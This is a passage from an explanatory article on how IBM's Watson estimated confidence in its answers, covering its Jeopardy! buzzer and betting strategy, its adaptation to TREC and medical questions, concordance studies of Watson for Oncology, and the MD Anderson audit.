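By this point each candidate had a long list of scores on unrelated scales. To combine them, IBM trained a statistical model on about 25,000 past clues with known answers. These yielded 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate, each described by 550 numbers and labelled right or wrong. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number *x* by a learned weight *β*, adds up the results and converts the total into a figure between 0 and 1:

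*E* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−*E*)).

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%. If one scorer adds 1 to that total, the confidence rises to 73%, and if a second scorer also adds 1, it rises to 88%. BBN's plain average of percentages could never be higher than the highest percentage in it. Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently did better.

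The final system applied such models in several phases. The first discarded all but the best 100 candidates, and a later one used a model retrained on only the top five, where finer distinctions matter. The system used separate weights for dates, puzzles and some other kinds of clue. Final Jeopardy, the single harder clue that ends each game, had too few past examples to train a model from scratch. IBM instead fed the general model's output into a second model, which learned how much to correct it for these clues.

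A scorer that compares dates returns nothing when a clue has no date. The usual remedy is to fill the gap with an average value, but DeepQA recorded the absence as information, which added 2.4 percentage points to accuracy. Together, the refinements to the model raised accuracy by 4.5 points over a single logistic regression, and raised precision by 5.9 points when the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest confidence scores. The larger gain in precision suggests that the refinements improved the ranking of answers by confidence as well as the answers themselves.

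### Results on past clues

By the end of 2008, DeepQA had been tested on 12,000 clues that IBM had kept out of training. When it answered only the 70% of clues with the highest confidence scores, about 70% of its answers were correct. It took two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over some 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds. By 2010, about 85% of its answers were correct when it answered the same share of clues.

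A rough calculation shows how much the confidence estimates contributed to this. Ferrucci and colleagues imply that Watson's accuracy on all clues was a little above 67%. If it was 70%, Watson would have the right answer to 70 of every 100 clues. It would answer the 70 clues it was most confident about and get 59.5 of them right on average, which leaves 10.5 right answers among the 30 it skipped. The confidence estimates thus separated clues with 85% right answers from clues with 35%.

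If every clue were worth one point, Watson would earn 70 − 30 = 40 points by answering all 100, but 59.5 − 10.5 = 49 by answering only the 70 it was most confident about. This benefit depends on the penalty. If each wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, the same 70 answers would lose 35 points overall, and Watson would have to be far more selective.

This is strong evidence for the kind of question tested. Even with 2,000 blind clues, of which Watson would answer 1,400, chance would shift an 85% result by only about two percentage points either way. But all the clues came from one programme, with its own writers and conventions, and IBM had thousands of similar clues to train Watson on.

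The results also mostly concern ranking. In *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, Murdock and Tesauro list three measures IBM used to account for confidence. One is precision when the system answers 70% of the questions, and another is average precision as that share ranges from 30% to 80%. The third takes the best result over all possible thresholds, so it assumes the right threshold has already been found. None of them tests calibration. Murdock and Tesauro accept that other measures may suit other fields better, since *Jeopardy!* is unusual in making the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one.

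### When to press the buzzer

Watson normally tried to buzz if its confidence in its top answer exceeded about 50%. In *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2013), Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues explain that this threshold maximises the expected score, though they had not shown that it was the best one for winning. Several former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought the threshold was much too low, since a player who buzzes at 50% gains nothing on average and risks giving an opponent the chance to answer.

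Their objection overlooks the cost of staying silent. If a player doesn't buzz, the opponents get a free chance to score. Let *G* be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and *N* the change, a negative number, if the player leaves the clue to the others. A wrong answer costs about *G*, and the opponents' chance at the clue then adds a further *N*. Buzzing at confidence *p* is worthwhile if

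*pG* + (1 − *p*)(*N* − *G*) ≥ *N*,

which simplifies to *p* ≥ *G* / (2*G* − *N*). For a human contestant facing a $1,000 clue early in the game, simulations put *G* at about 3.25 percentage points and *N* at about −0.96. The threshold is then 3.25 ÷ 7.46, or 44%. Tesauro and colleagues still thought that 50% might have been prudent for Watson, which was slightly overconfident around that level and whose wrong answers often gave the right one away to its opponents.

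The threshold could change a lot late in a game. Players can at most double their money in Final Jeopardy, so a leader with more than twice the second player's score has already won, which is called a lockout. Tesauro and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a $2,000 clue just before Final Jeopardy, when the opponents had $13,000 and $6,600.

| Watson's score | Best threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
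| Just under $13,000 | 12% | A right answer would take the lead |
| Just over $13,000 | 65% | A wrong answer would lose the lead |
| $23,000 | Never buzz | Even a right answer would not bring a lockout |
| $25,000 | 0% | A right answer would bring a lockout, and a wrong one would do no real harm |

An answer with 40% confidence would therefore be worth giving at $25,000 but not at $23,000, even though the clue and the evidence are the same. In *Knowing what it knows*, a post on IBM's research blog, Lenchner adds that if Watson was leading and could lose only by buzzing in with a wrong answer, it would stay silent however confident it was.

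A player who uncovers a Daily Double must respond, but first decides how much to bet. To set the bet, Watson estimated its chance of answering correctly from its results on earlier clues in the same category. In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its opponents had $4,200 each. It had answered all four previous clues in the category correctly, which put its estimate at 75%. Ignoring risk, the best bet at that confidence was about $9,300. At 45% it would have been the $5 minimum, and at 85% the full $11,000. Because IBM had added limits on risk, Watson bet $6,700, and it answered correctly.

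These bets let IBM measure how much confidence estimates helped Watson win. In simulated games, Watson won 61% of the time with rule-of-thumb betting. Calculated bets that assumed the same confidence for every Daily Double raised that to 64%, and using Watson's actual estimates raised it to 67%. Estimating which Daily Doubles Watson was likely to get right therefore added three percentage points, through a decision it made only once or twice a game.

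### The percentages on the screen

In the televised practice round, viewers could see Watson's top three answers, its confidence in each and a line marking the confidence it needed to buzz in. IBM's animated globe on the contestants' podium turned green when Watson's confidence was high.

The buzzer threshold made calibration important, but the published evidence on Watson's calibration is thin. None of IBM's four papers on DeepQA and game strategy discussed here plots Watson's confidence against the share of its answers that were right, and Tesauro and colleagues report slight overconfidence near 50% without a figure. In February 2011, by one listener's account, IBM's Chris Welty told a university audience that answers marked 50% were right half the time and answers marked 80% were wrong 20% of the time. That would be excellent calibration, but it is a verbal summary and slightly more favourable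 than the later paper by Tesauro and colleagues.

The training procedure is one possible cause of the overconfidence. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1, and IBM found that the system performed best when each wrong example counted half as much as a right one. In a logistic regression, that weighting by itself doubles the estimated odds that a candidate is right. A candidate with a true chance of one in three, or odds of 1 to 2, would be given odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. IBM didn't make this connection in its papers, and if the overconfidence was only slight, something else in the system must have offset most of the effect.

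Viewers also noticed that the three percentages sometimes added up to more than 100%. This could happen because IBM trained the model on each candidate as a separate yes-or-no case, and the formula didn't force the percentages for a clue to add up to 100%. If two candidates for one clue both had the kind of evidence that went with a right answer in 60% of past cases, each would get 60%, for a total of 120%. DeepQA also gave the model some scores that compared a candidate with its rivals, which would have made such totals less common but still possible.

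If the two candidates are different answers and only one can be right, figures that total more than 100% can't both be correct probabilities for that clue. They can still be calibrated over many clues, if candidates marked 60%, for example, are right 60% of the time. If the candidates are two versions of the same answer that the system failed to merge, like the two Wynns, both can be right, and the total can exceed 100% without error. Either way, the total made little difference to the game because Watson could give only its top answer.

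### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson made its best-known mistake in February 2011, in Final Jeopardy of the first of its two televised games against Jennings and another champion, Brad Rutter. The category was U.S. Cities, and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson responded "What is Toronto?????" According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the five question marks indicated a substantial lack of confidence.

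Accounts of Watson's confidence differ. eWeek's *IBM's Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* put it at about 30%, while members of IBM's team reportedly told an audience that week that it was about 13%, with Chicago second at 11%. At either level, Watson normally would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but every player must answer in Final Jeopardy. Earlier in the same game, Watson also had to answer a Daily Double and got it right at 32% confidence, according to Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2*.

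David Ferrucci, who led the project, gave several explanations for the mistake. Category titles in *Jeopardy!* are often misleading, so Watson had learned to give them little weight, and the clue itself didn't contain the words "U.S. city". Some places in the United States are also called Toronto, and the Canadian city has an American League baseball team.

The mistake cost little because Watson had bet only $947 of its $36,681, as IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* recorded. Contestants see only the category when they bet, so eWeek was wrong to attribute the small bet to Watson's low confidence in its answer. Tesauro and colleagues explain that Watson used a separate estimate of its likely accuracy, based on the category title and trained on thousands of past Final Jeopardy categories. They name U.S. Cities as one of the categories in which this estimate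 was unusually low. The small bet therefore counts in favour of IBM's confidence estimate for the category. The low confidence in "Toronto" came after the bet and affected only the question marks.

Watson won the two-game match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Its practice games are better evidence of its strength because there were more of them. It won 47 of 73 (64%) against ordinary former contestants and then, after improvements, 39 of 55 (71%) against players who had reached the late rounds of the show's Tournament of Champions. These records don't separately measure how good its confidence estimates were, because Watson was also very quick on the buzzer. IBM estimated that when both human opponents also tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 80% of the time against average players and 70% against the best.

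### Moving DeepQA to TREC questions

IBM also tested whether DeepQA could handle questions from outside the game. In 2008 it ran the unmodified system on TREC questions. It then worked with Carnegie Mellon to add components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that recognised the answer types common at TREC, retrained the ranking model on TREC questions, and ran the test again. IBM repeated the experiment in 2010 with an improved DeepQA and a model that started from what it had learned on *Jeopardy!* clues.

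| Year | Accuracy on TREC questions before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 35% | above 60% |
| 2010 | 51% | 67% |

The adapted system did much better than PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, both of which had stayed below 50% on TREC questions, the task they were designed for. Finding and adding the new components took only a few weeks. Ferrucci and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the architecture is adaptable, though they acknowledge that it was a single experiment. Because IBM retrained the system and added the new components together, the results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

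In 2008 DeepQA answered more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. Before IBM adapted it to TREC questions, it answered only 35% of those correctly, although their form is much simpler. DeepQA used the same weights to choose its answers and to calculate its confidence in them, and those weights reflected which kinds of evidence had been reliable on *Jeopardy!* clues. If its average confidence on TREC questions had stayed at a level suited to *Jeopardy!*, it would have been overconfident by at least 15 points. IBM reported only accuracy for this test, so whether that happened is unknown. The results also don't show whether retraining restored the confidence ranking along with the accuracy.

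IBM could retrain DeepQA because TREC had years of questions with answers judged by NIST's assessors. Anyone moving DeepQA to another field would need a similar collection for that field to learn new weights and check the resulting confidence. They would also need a new threshold, since the 50% threshold was based on the rules of Jeopardy!. By 2010 IBM had begun adapting the system to medicine.

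## Tests of Watson on medical questions and cancer cases

On *Jeopardy!*, Watson could give only one answer, but a doctor with a puzzling patient also wants to know what else the illness might be. The medical version that IBM demonstrated in 2011 therefore listed several possible diagnoses, each with a percentage, according to Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011). The magazine pointed out that 80% confidence is plenty for a quiz show bet, but in a clinic it leaves a one in five chance that the patient has something else. If doctors are to act on these percentages, the system has to be calibrated as well as good at ranking diagnoses.

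### Quiz questions for doctors

To retrain DeepQA for medicine, IBM used 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a contest that the American College of Physicians runs for trainee doctors. The questions are much like *Jeopardy!* clues. In one, contestants must name the gene whose mutations cause familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited bowel disease (the answer is APC). According to slides that NIST published about the project, IBM also added textbooks and clinical guidelines to the document collection and wrote new components to handle medical language.

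Ferrucci and colleagues reported Watson's results on medical questions in *Watson: Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), which William Hersh, a professor of medical informatics, reviewed in The Health Care Blog's *Chapter Nine*. On 188 questions kept out of training, a baseline version had the right answer among its top ten for 49%, and the fully adapted version for 77%. In a sample this small, chance could shift the second figure by about six points either way, but it can't account for the 28-point gain. Counting a right answer anywhere in the top ten is generous, though, and the slides also mention a stricter measure, the precision of the top answer when the system chose to answer. As in *Jeopardy!*, that measure depends on confidence ranking and doesn't test calibration.

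Hersh objected that IBM hadn't compared Watson with Google or with PubMed, the search engine for medical literature. When he typed the paper's three sample questions into Google, the right answer appeared at the top each time. He also objected that IBM hadn't published the 188 test questions and that no doctor had used the system on a real problem.

### Exam cases

Medical licensing exams use longer questions, which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment. One describes a 63-year-old with a tremor at rest, an unexpressive face and difficulty walking, and asks which part of the nervous system is affected. The symptoms and the answer may appear only in separate documents. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that IBM built for such cases.

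WatsonPaths first picked out the findings in the case and then asked Watson short questions about them, such as what causes a tremor at rest. It kept several of the answers and linked them to the findings in a graph, setting the strength of each link to Watson's confidence in that answer. It also worked backwards from the exam's answer choices. In this example, the graph linked the tremor to Parkinson's disease, and Parkinson's to the substantia nigra, a region of the midbrain. WatsonPaths then used the whole graph to calculate a confidence for each answer choice.

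Any error in Watson's confidence therefore affected the final result. Lally and colleagues warn that good confidence estimates require representative training questions, and they had too few that resembled the short questions WatsonPaths generated. They used Doctor's Dilemma questions instead, although each of those has one right answer, unlike a question such as "What causes hypertension?" A final model, trained on 1,000 complete cases, then adjusted the confidence.

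The test used 500 new multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 19.8%. The two baselines were a text search that counted how often each answer choice appeared in 100 retrieved passages, and the medical version of Watson, which worked on the whole case at once. Lally and colleagues measured accuracy and also revived the confidence-weighted score from TREC 2002. The last column below shows how much of the possible improvement over random order each system achieved, calculated as for BBN's runs.

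| Questions | System | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | Text search | 30.6% | 42.9% | 34% |
| | Watson | 42.0% | 59.8% | 49% |
| | WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 67.5% | 55% |
| 156 on diagnosis | Text search | 41.0% | 52.1% | 30% |
| | Watson | 53.8% | 75.3% | 64% |
| | WatsonPaths | 64.1% | 81.8% | 62% |

Over all 500 questions, WatsonPaths answered more questions correctly than Watson and was better at ranking its answers by confidence. On the diagnosis questions, it answered more correctly but ranked its answers no better, and the difference in confidence-weighted score was not statistically significant.

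Neither measure tests calibration. The system also relied on exactly one of the choices being right, which is true of an exam but not of the diagnoses a doctor has in mind.

### Confident mistakes at MD Anderson

IBM worked with two rival hospitals on cancer treatment. At one of them, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, researchers used Watson to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, a project the hospital later cancelled. Their conference abstract, *MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered By IBM Watson* (2014), includes a direct count of the mistakes the system made with high confidence.

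The researchers loaded 400 past cases into the system and tested its suggestions for standard treatment on 200 leukaemia cases. They counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the decision of MD Anderson's doctors, and overall accuracy was 82.6%. What they called false positives, wrong suggestions made with high confidence, came to 2.9%, and false negatives, correct suggestions made with low confidence, to 0.4%.

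At face value, these results are very good. If all three percentages are shares of the same total, 17.4% of suggestions were wrong, and the system was highly confident in only a sixth of those. About 97% of its high-confidence suggestions would then have been right, compared with about 3% of its low-confidence ones.

However, the reported percentages can't all be shares of the 200 test cases. One case out of 200 is 0.5%, so neither 0.4% nor 82.6% is possible. The researchers may have counted several suggestions per patient, or calculated the three percentages from different totals. They also didn't define high confidence. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false positives and increase the false negatives even if the system stayed the same. The 2.9% is therefore weak evidence about how often a doctor would have met a confident mistake, even at MD Anderson.

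The project later switched from leukaemia to lung cancer, and BioWorld reported an accuracy of almost 90%. An IBM spokesperson told BioWorld that the company was working with MD Anderson to publish the pilot's results.

### From percentages to three colours

IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, came from its work with the other hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Under the early plan, doctors would see a list of treatment options with a confidence rating for each, as The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology* reported in 2013. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* gave the example of a 95% rating, which could help an oncologist choose among 28 chemotherapy combinations.

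The first prototype dealt with lung cancer. Its developers trained it on 420 invented cases and 525 real, anonymised ones, according to *Beyond Jeopardy!* (2013), a conference abstract. They found that published guidelines were sometimes not specific enough. In 11% of cases, for instance, doctors had to treat a dangerous secondary tumour before they could start the treatment in the guidelines. Where the guidelines lacked detail, the system followed Sloan Kettering's own practice.

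That practice strongly influenced the finished product. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors trained Watson and could enter their own recommendations even when the evidence was thin. They and IBM's engineers took nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. Watson also took in millions of pages of medical literature, but *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* cautions that its recommendations came from the doctors' training and not from its own insights into those pages.

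A doctor using Watson for Oncology had to supply a structured description of the patient. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, list what their team entered: age, sex, medical history, cancer stage, earlier chemotherapy, certain gene mutations, the number of lymph nodes examined and several other findings. The system then sorted treatments into three categories:

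| Label | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | green | strong evidence supports the treatment |
| For consideration | amber | a suitable alternative, depending on the doctor's judgment |
| Not recommended | red | the patient has a contraindication, or strong evidence counts against the treatment |

None of the three categories is a probability. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* calls the options "confidence-ranked", so an internal score may have determined their order, but hospitals that used the product describe the categories and no percentages. Kim and colleagues note that the scoring algorithms were confidential. Without percentages, hospitals had no stated probabilities to compare with their results, and none of the concordance studies described below tested calibration.

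A green label also differs from Watson's confidence in a *Jeopardy!* answer. It describes the evidence for a treatment in a certain kind of patient, but doesn't measure the chance that the system has classified this patient correctly. If someone entered the wrong cancer stage, the standard treatment for that stage could still be labeled green.

Watson for Oncology could abstain, but only on types of case fixed in advance. When a hospital in Beijing entered a case of an unsupported type, the system marked it as out of scope and recommended nothing, according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*. This protected patients with unusual cancers, but the system gave no warning when it was likely to get a supported case wrong.

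### Three results from one hospital

Most published tests of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation agreed with that of a group of doctors. The best known comes from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) covers 638 breast cancers for which the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists, had chosen a treatment between 2014 and 2016. Watson assessed the same cases in 2016, and the paper reports 93% concordance. Three of its eleven authors worked for IBM's Watson Health division, and a fourth had retired from IBM.

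In a *Journal Review* critique of the paper, health informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018) drew attention to two much lower figures from the same cases. He reported that the board's original choice was among Watson's "recommended" treatments in 46% of cases, and that including the "for consideration" treatments raised this to 73%. The board then re-reviewed, blinded, the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, and its new decisions raised concordance to 93%.

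The board had good reason to look again, because some of its decisions dated from 2014 and Watson in 2016 could draw on newer drugs and guidelines. But the board reconsidered only the cases where it had disagreed with Watson, so concordance could not fall. About three-quarters of those disagreements, some 127 cases, disappeared. If the board had also reviewed the roughly 466 agreements and moved away from Watson's options in 10% of them, final concordance would have been about 86%. Coiera therefore trusts only the first comparison.

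Coiera also objects to counting the amber treatments without reporting how many there were. Suppose a patient could reasonably have any of eight treatments and Watson marks five of them green or amber. A board that picked one of the eight at random would agree with Watson 63% of the time. Guessing was known to score 19.8% in the WatsonPaths test, but the 93% agreement rate has no such baseline. Coiera suggests reporting how far down Watson's list the board's choice appeared, much as TREC did with its systems' five guesses.

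Two oncology fellows read the patients' records and entered the data by hand, and nobody checked whether they would have coded the same case the same way. Coiera suspects the fellows did the harder part of the work. The study also left out four rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

Concordance varied a lot with the kind of case. The Hospitalist, covering an earlier conference presentation, reported that before the board's second look it was 79% for the 514 cancers that had not spread and 46% for the 124 that had. For cancers that had spread and lacked the HER2 receptor, a target for certain drugs, it was 35%. S.P. Somashekhar, who led the study, explained that HER2-negative tumours have more treatment options than triple-negative ones, where concordance was higher. That is plausible, so a low figure may reflect a wide choice of reasonable treatments as much as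 poor advice.

### Results from other countries

Hospitals elsewhere in Asia ran similar comparisons. The results below from India, Thailand and China come from *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*. The South Korean results come from Kim and colleagues and, for gastric cancer, from IBM.

| Country | Breast | Lung | Bowel | Gastric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% colon, 92.7% rectal | |
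| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% (stage II colon) | |
| South Korea | | | 87.0% | 49% |

Many of the groups were small. The South Korean bowel cancer study had 69 patients, and a gastric cancer study at the same hospital had 65. A later, larger review in Thailand covered 590 cases of nine cancers. Overall concordance was almost the same for past cases (81%) and new ones (80%), but it rose from 56% to 78% for cervical cancer and fell from 79% to 63% for ovarian cancer. With the cases divided among nine cancers and two periods, these changes may be partly chance.

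Kim and colleagues give the most detailed reasons for disagreement. Watson's "recommended" treatments included the team's choice in only 46.4% of their cases, although almost all of the team's choices followed the main US guidelines. Those guidelines often allow several drug combinations, and Watson and the team ranked them differently. Watson tended to rank older combinations above ones with the drugs oxaliplatin or bevacizumab, and it advised against oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because of nerve damage. Cost was another reason. Both Watson and the team recommended regorafenib for some patients with advanced rectal cancer, but South Korea's public insurance didn't cover it, so some of them received a cheaper drug. In China, the main reason for disagreement was economic.

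A system trained in New York can't be expected to know what a patient in Incheon can afford. A green label didn't show the local doctor how far Sloan Kettering's preferences applied there, though the system's designers might say it was the doctor's job to adjust for such differences. Lally and colleagues recall an earlier case of this problem, a 1970s program for diagnosing abdominal pain that matched experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where it was built but failed to adapt to other hospitals.

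Doctors' agreement with Watson may also depend on whether they had seen its advice. In the smaller gastric cancer study, *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), the team referred to Watson's choice when making its final decision, so some of the agreement may be the result of the advice. Results for another program, OncoDoc2, included in the review *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, suggest the effect can be large. Breast cancer teams agreed with OncoDoc2 in 72.9% of cases when they worked without it and in 93.4% when they used it.

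### Pooling the studies

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies of 2,463 patients in India, China and South Korea. In seven of the nine, the doctors were not blinded or the researchers didn't say. For 1,738 patients, the studies recorded how Watson had classified the treatment that the doctors chose:

| Watson's label for the doctors' choice | Patients | Share |
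|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not available in Watson | 110 | 6.3% |

The main result of the meta-analysis is 81.5% concordance, or 1,473 of 1,807 patients. The count of 1,473 appears to be a mistake, since the paper's counts for early and late stages add up to 1,522, or 84.2%. If only "recommended" treatments count, concordance falls to 52.7% of all 2,463 patients.

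Manipal's breast cancer cases make up over a third of the 1,807 cases. The counts add up only if Zhou and colleagues used the result from after the board's second review. Using the 73% from the first comparison would lower the pooled figure from 84% to about 77%. The paper's counts by cancer type give 89% for breast cancer, 85% for bowel cancer, 80% for lung cancer and 58% for gastric cancer.

A later review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology, with concordance ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. This range is so wide that an average is a poor guide to any one hospital. Concordance was generally lower for advanced cancers and older patients, where a second opinion might be most welcome, and at hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments.

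### Agreement and correctness

Even perfect concordance would not show that Watson was right, because the doctors might be wrong. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, a tumour board chooses it 90% of the time, and Watson agrees with the board in 93% of cases. Watson's accuracy could then be anywhere from 83%, if the board was right in every disagreement, to 97%, if Watson was. The concordance figure therefore doesn't show whether Watson is better or worse than the board.

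A study at Guy's Cancer Centre in London shows how much experts disagree with one another. Khanbhai, Patkar and colleagues (2024), in *Breast Cancer Decision Support*, asked two oncologists and two surgeons to agree on the best treatment for patients whose cases the hospital's team had already discussed. The panel's choice matched the team's original decision in only 88% of 208 cases. Watson, after adjustments for local practice, matched the panel in 92% of 213 cases. On that evidence, Watson agreed with the panel about as often as the hospital's team had, though the panel's members knew what Watson had suggested.

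Khanbhai and colleagues also report a much worse result for Watson. To test whether software could handle routine patients without a meeting of specialists, they selected 165 who seemed suitable. Watson matched the panel on 78.8% of these, while Deontics, a rival program that follows written guidelines, matched it on 98.8%. They conclude that Watson would have been unsafe for this purpose.

Their figures for Watson are hard to reconcile. Watson disagreed with the panel on 16 of the 213 patients in the first comparison but on 35 of the 165 in the second, all of whom were among the original 213. This is possibly because the panel revised its decisions in 2023, whereas Watson's recommendations dated from 2020. Deontics used 2023 guidelines, and one author is the chief medical officer of the company that makes it. The comparison is therefore unfair to Watson, but it shows that advice can become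 outdated and still be labelled green.

It is more useful for doctors to know whether Watson's advice changes what they do. IBM Watson Health reported that it did in 13.6% of cases in one study, according to the journalist Carlett Spike. That would matter a great deal if the changes were improvements, but the figure would also include any cases in which doctors gave up a good plan for a worse one.

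Few researchers followed patients to find out whether Watson's advice helped them. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, examined the link between concordance and prognosis in gastric cancer. Such comparisons are difficult to interpret because doctors and Watson agreed less often about older patients and those with advanced disease, who also tend to die sooner. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice could therefore live longer even if the advice made no difference. A trial that gave Watson's advice to a random half of doctors or patients would avoid this problem. Coiera regards concordance as a technical check to pass before such a trial.

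IBM's defenders had a reasonable case for using expert agreement in the meantime. Cancer treatment has no answer key like the one for *Jeopardy!* clues. Survival takes years to measure, and nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on a different drug. One of IBM's cancer doctors wrote in a company blog post that trusted colleagues sometimes gave several reasonable opinions on the same case. On this view, Watson's recommendation was one more opinion, and the 49% agreement rate in South Korea reflected local guidelines and drug supplies.

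This defence is weak because it makes almost any result look good. IBM presented high concordance as a sign that Watson's advice was sound. When concordance was lower, the company could reply, as Pulse Nigeria reported, that a system that always agreed with doctors would add little. Both arguments can be true of particular patients, but if IBM can use either one, no concordance figure would count against Watson.

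Researchers could have learned more from expert opinion without waiting for survival data. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch team rejected the simple count of agreements and planned to score each treatment from −2 to +2 according to how Watson's advice compared with national guidelines. That would separate a difference in preference from a direct contradiction, such as the 166 cases in which doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against. An older alternative is to judge the program and the doctors by the same standard. In the 1970s, Stanford's MYCIN program for choosing antibiotics proposed acceptable treatment in only 69% of cases, but most infectious disease experts did worse, according to the slides published by NIST.

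## Audits, leaked documents and press reports from hospitals

The concordance studies left out how hospitals bought the technology, how much work it took to run and what IBM's own staff thought of it. An audit of the MD Anderson project and leaked IBM slides about Watson for Oncology revealed some of this in 2017 and 2018.

### The audit at MD Anderson

MD Anderson and IBM started work in 2012 on the Oncology Expert Advisor, which they hoped would suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. By September 2016 the hospital had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose job was to write a business plan for any resulting products. The advisor was still not in clinical use, and no other hospital had tried it.

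The University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, published an audit of the project in January 2017. According to Ars Technica, the auditors found that most of the contracts had not gone through competitive bidding and that some lacked proper authorisation. Some fees were just below the amount that required approval from the university's Board of Regents. MD Anderson had paid invoices whether or not it had received the services. It had also spent donations before they arrived, leaving the project with a deficit of $11.59 million.

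Lynda Chin, who led the project until 2015, regarded it as research and did not take it through the hospital's IT approval process. The auditors thought the IT department should have overseen it. The pilots for leukaemia and lung cancer drew on the hospital's old records system, ClinicStation. MD Anderson then moved to a commercial system called Epic, and nobody updated the advisor to work with it. Staff told the auditors that testing could not resume until the advisor had been connected to Epic and given current information on drugs and trials. Without the connection, the advisor could give advice that suited a patient's old record but was wrong for the patient's current condition.

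Even the old records had been difficult to process. In an interview republished by Scientific American, Chin said her team spent countless hours training Watson to handle doctors' acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. She also thought a single hospital had too few patients to show which groups respond to which treatments, even if it had 10,000 people with lung cancer.

The audit is strong evidence about contracts but very weak evidence of how good Watson's advice was. The University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report Fiscal Year 2017* (2017) says the aim was to assess procurement, and it reports a failure to apply adequate procedures consistently. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that the 48-page document does not evaluate the advisor's scientific or functional capabilities.

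People on both sides nevertheless used the audit as a verdict on the technology. Engadget (2017) reported that the audit called Watson "not ready" for full use. The longer extract in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* shows that the auditors were quoting that phrase from the hospital's agreement with IBM, which prohibited using the system to treat patients, except as needed to test it. That may reflect unfinished testing as much as bad advice.

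IBM said that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer "as reported in the state's finding". The auditors had not measured this. Hospital staff had told them that an internal pilot came close to 90%, and MM&M reports that IBM elsewhere described the figure as agreement with experts. IBM's statement therefore made an unpublished result on agreement with experts look as if a state audit had confirmed it as accuracy.

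In *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Chin told Xconomy that the advisor was a technical success. She said the contractors had delivered what they owed, though not exactly as the contract had described it 18 months earlier, and that IT leaders had attended the project's weekly meetings. She admitted signing one change order by mistake. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, understood the case for treating the project as research but wanted better records to support such payments. Ronald DePinho, MD Anderson's president and Chin's husband, said the hospital had paused the work to develop a more mature plan for selling the system. IBM called the pilot a success and said the hospital could probably have taken it further.

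The commentator Thomas Dinsmore blames poor leadership. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, he notes that the regents approved a trial phase with outside partners in February 2014, 30 months before IBM ended its support. He suspects that other hospitals refused to upload confidential records to MD Anderson's part of IBM's cloud. This is a guess, but it would explain why the system was never used outside MD Anderson.

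### Doctors' experience of Watson for Oncology

Unlike MD Anderson's advisor, Watson for Oncology reached patients. In September 2017 the medical news site STAT published an investigation of it based on interviews with dozens of doctors, IBM executives and others. Scientific American republished the article. By then IBM had been selling the product for three years, at $200 to $1,000 per patient for a package that could include other Watson tools, and a few dozen hospitals had adopted it.

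STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers and three Sloan Kettering oncologists decide what Watson should recommend for bladder cancer. One question was how to treat cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Surgery to remove the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence", but the doctors still had to choose a colour.

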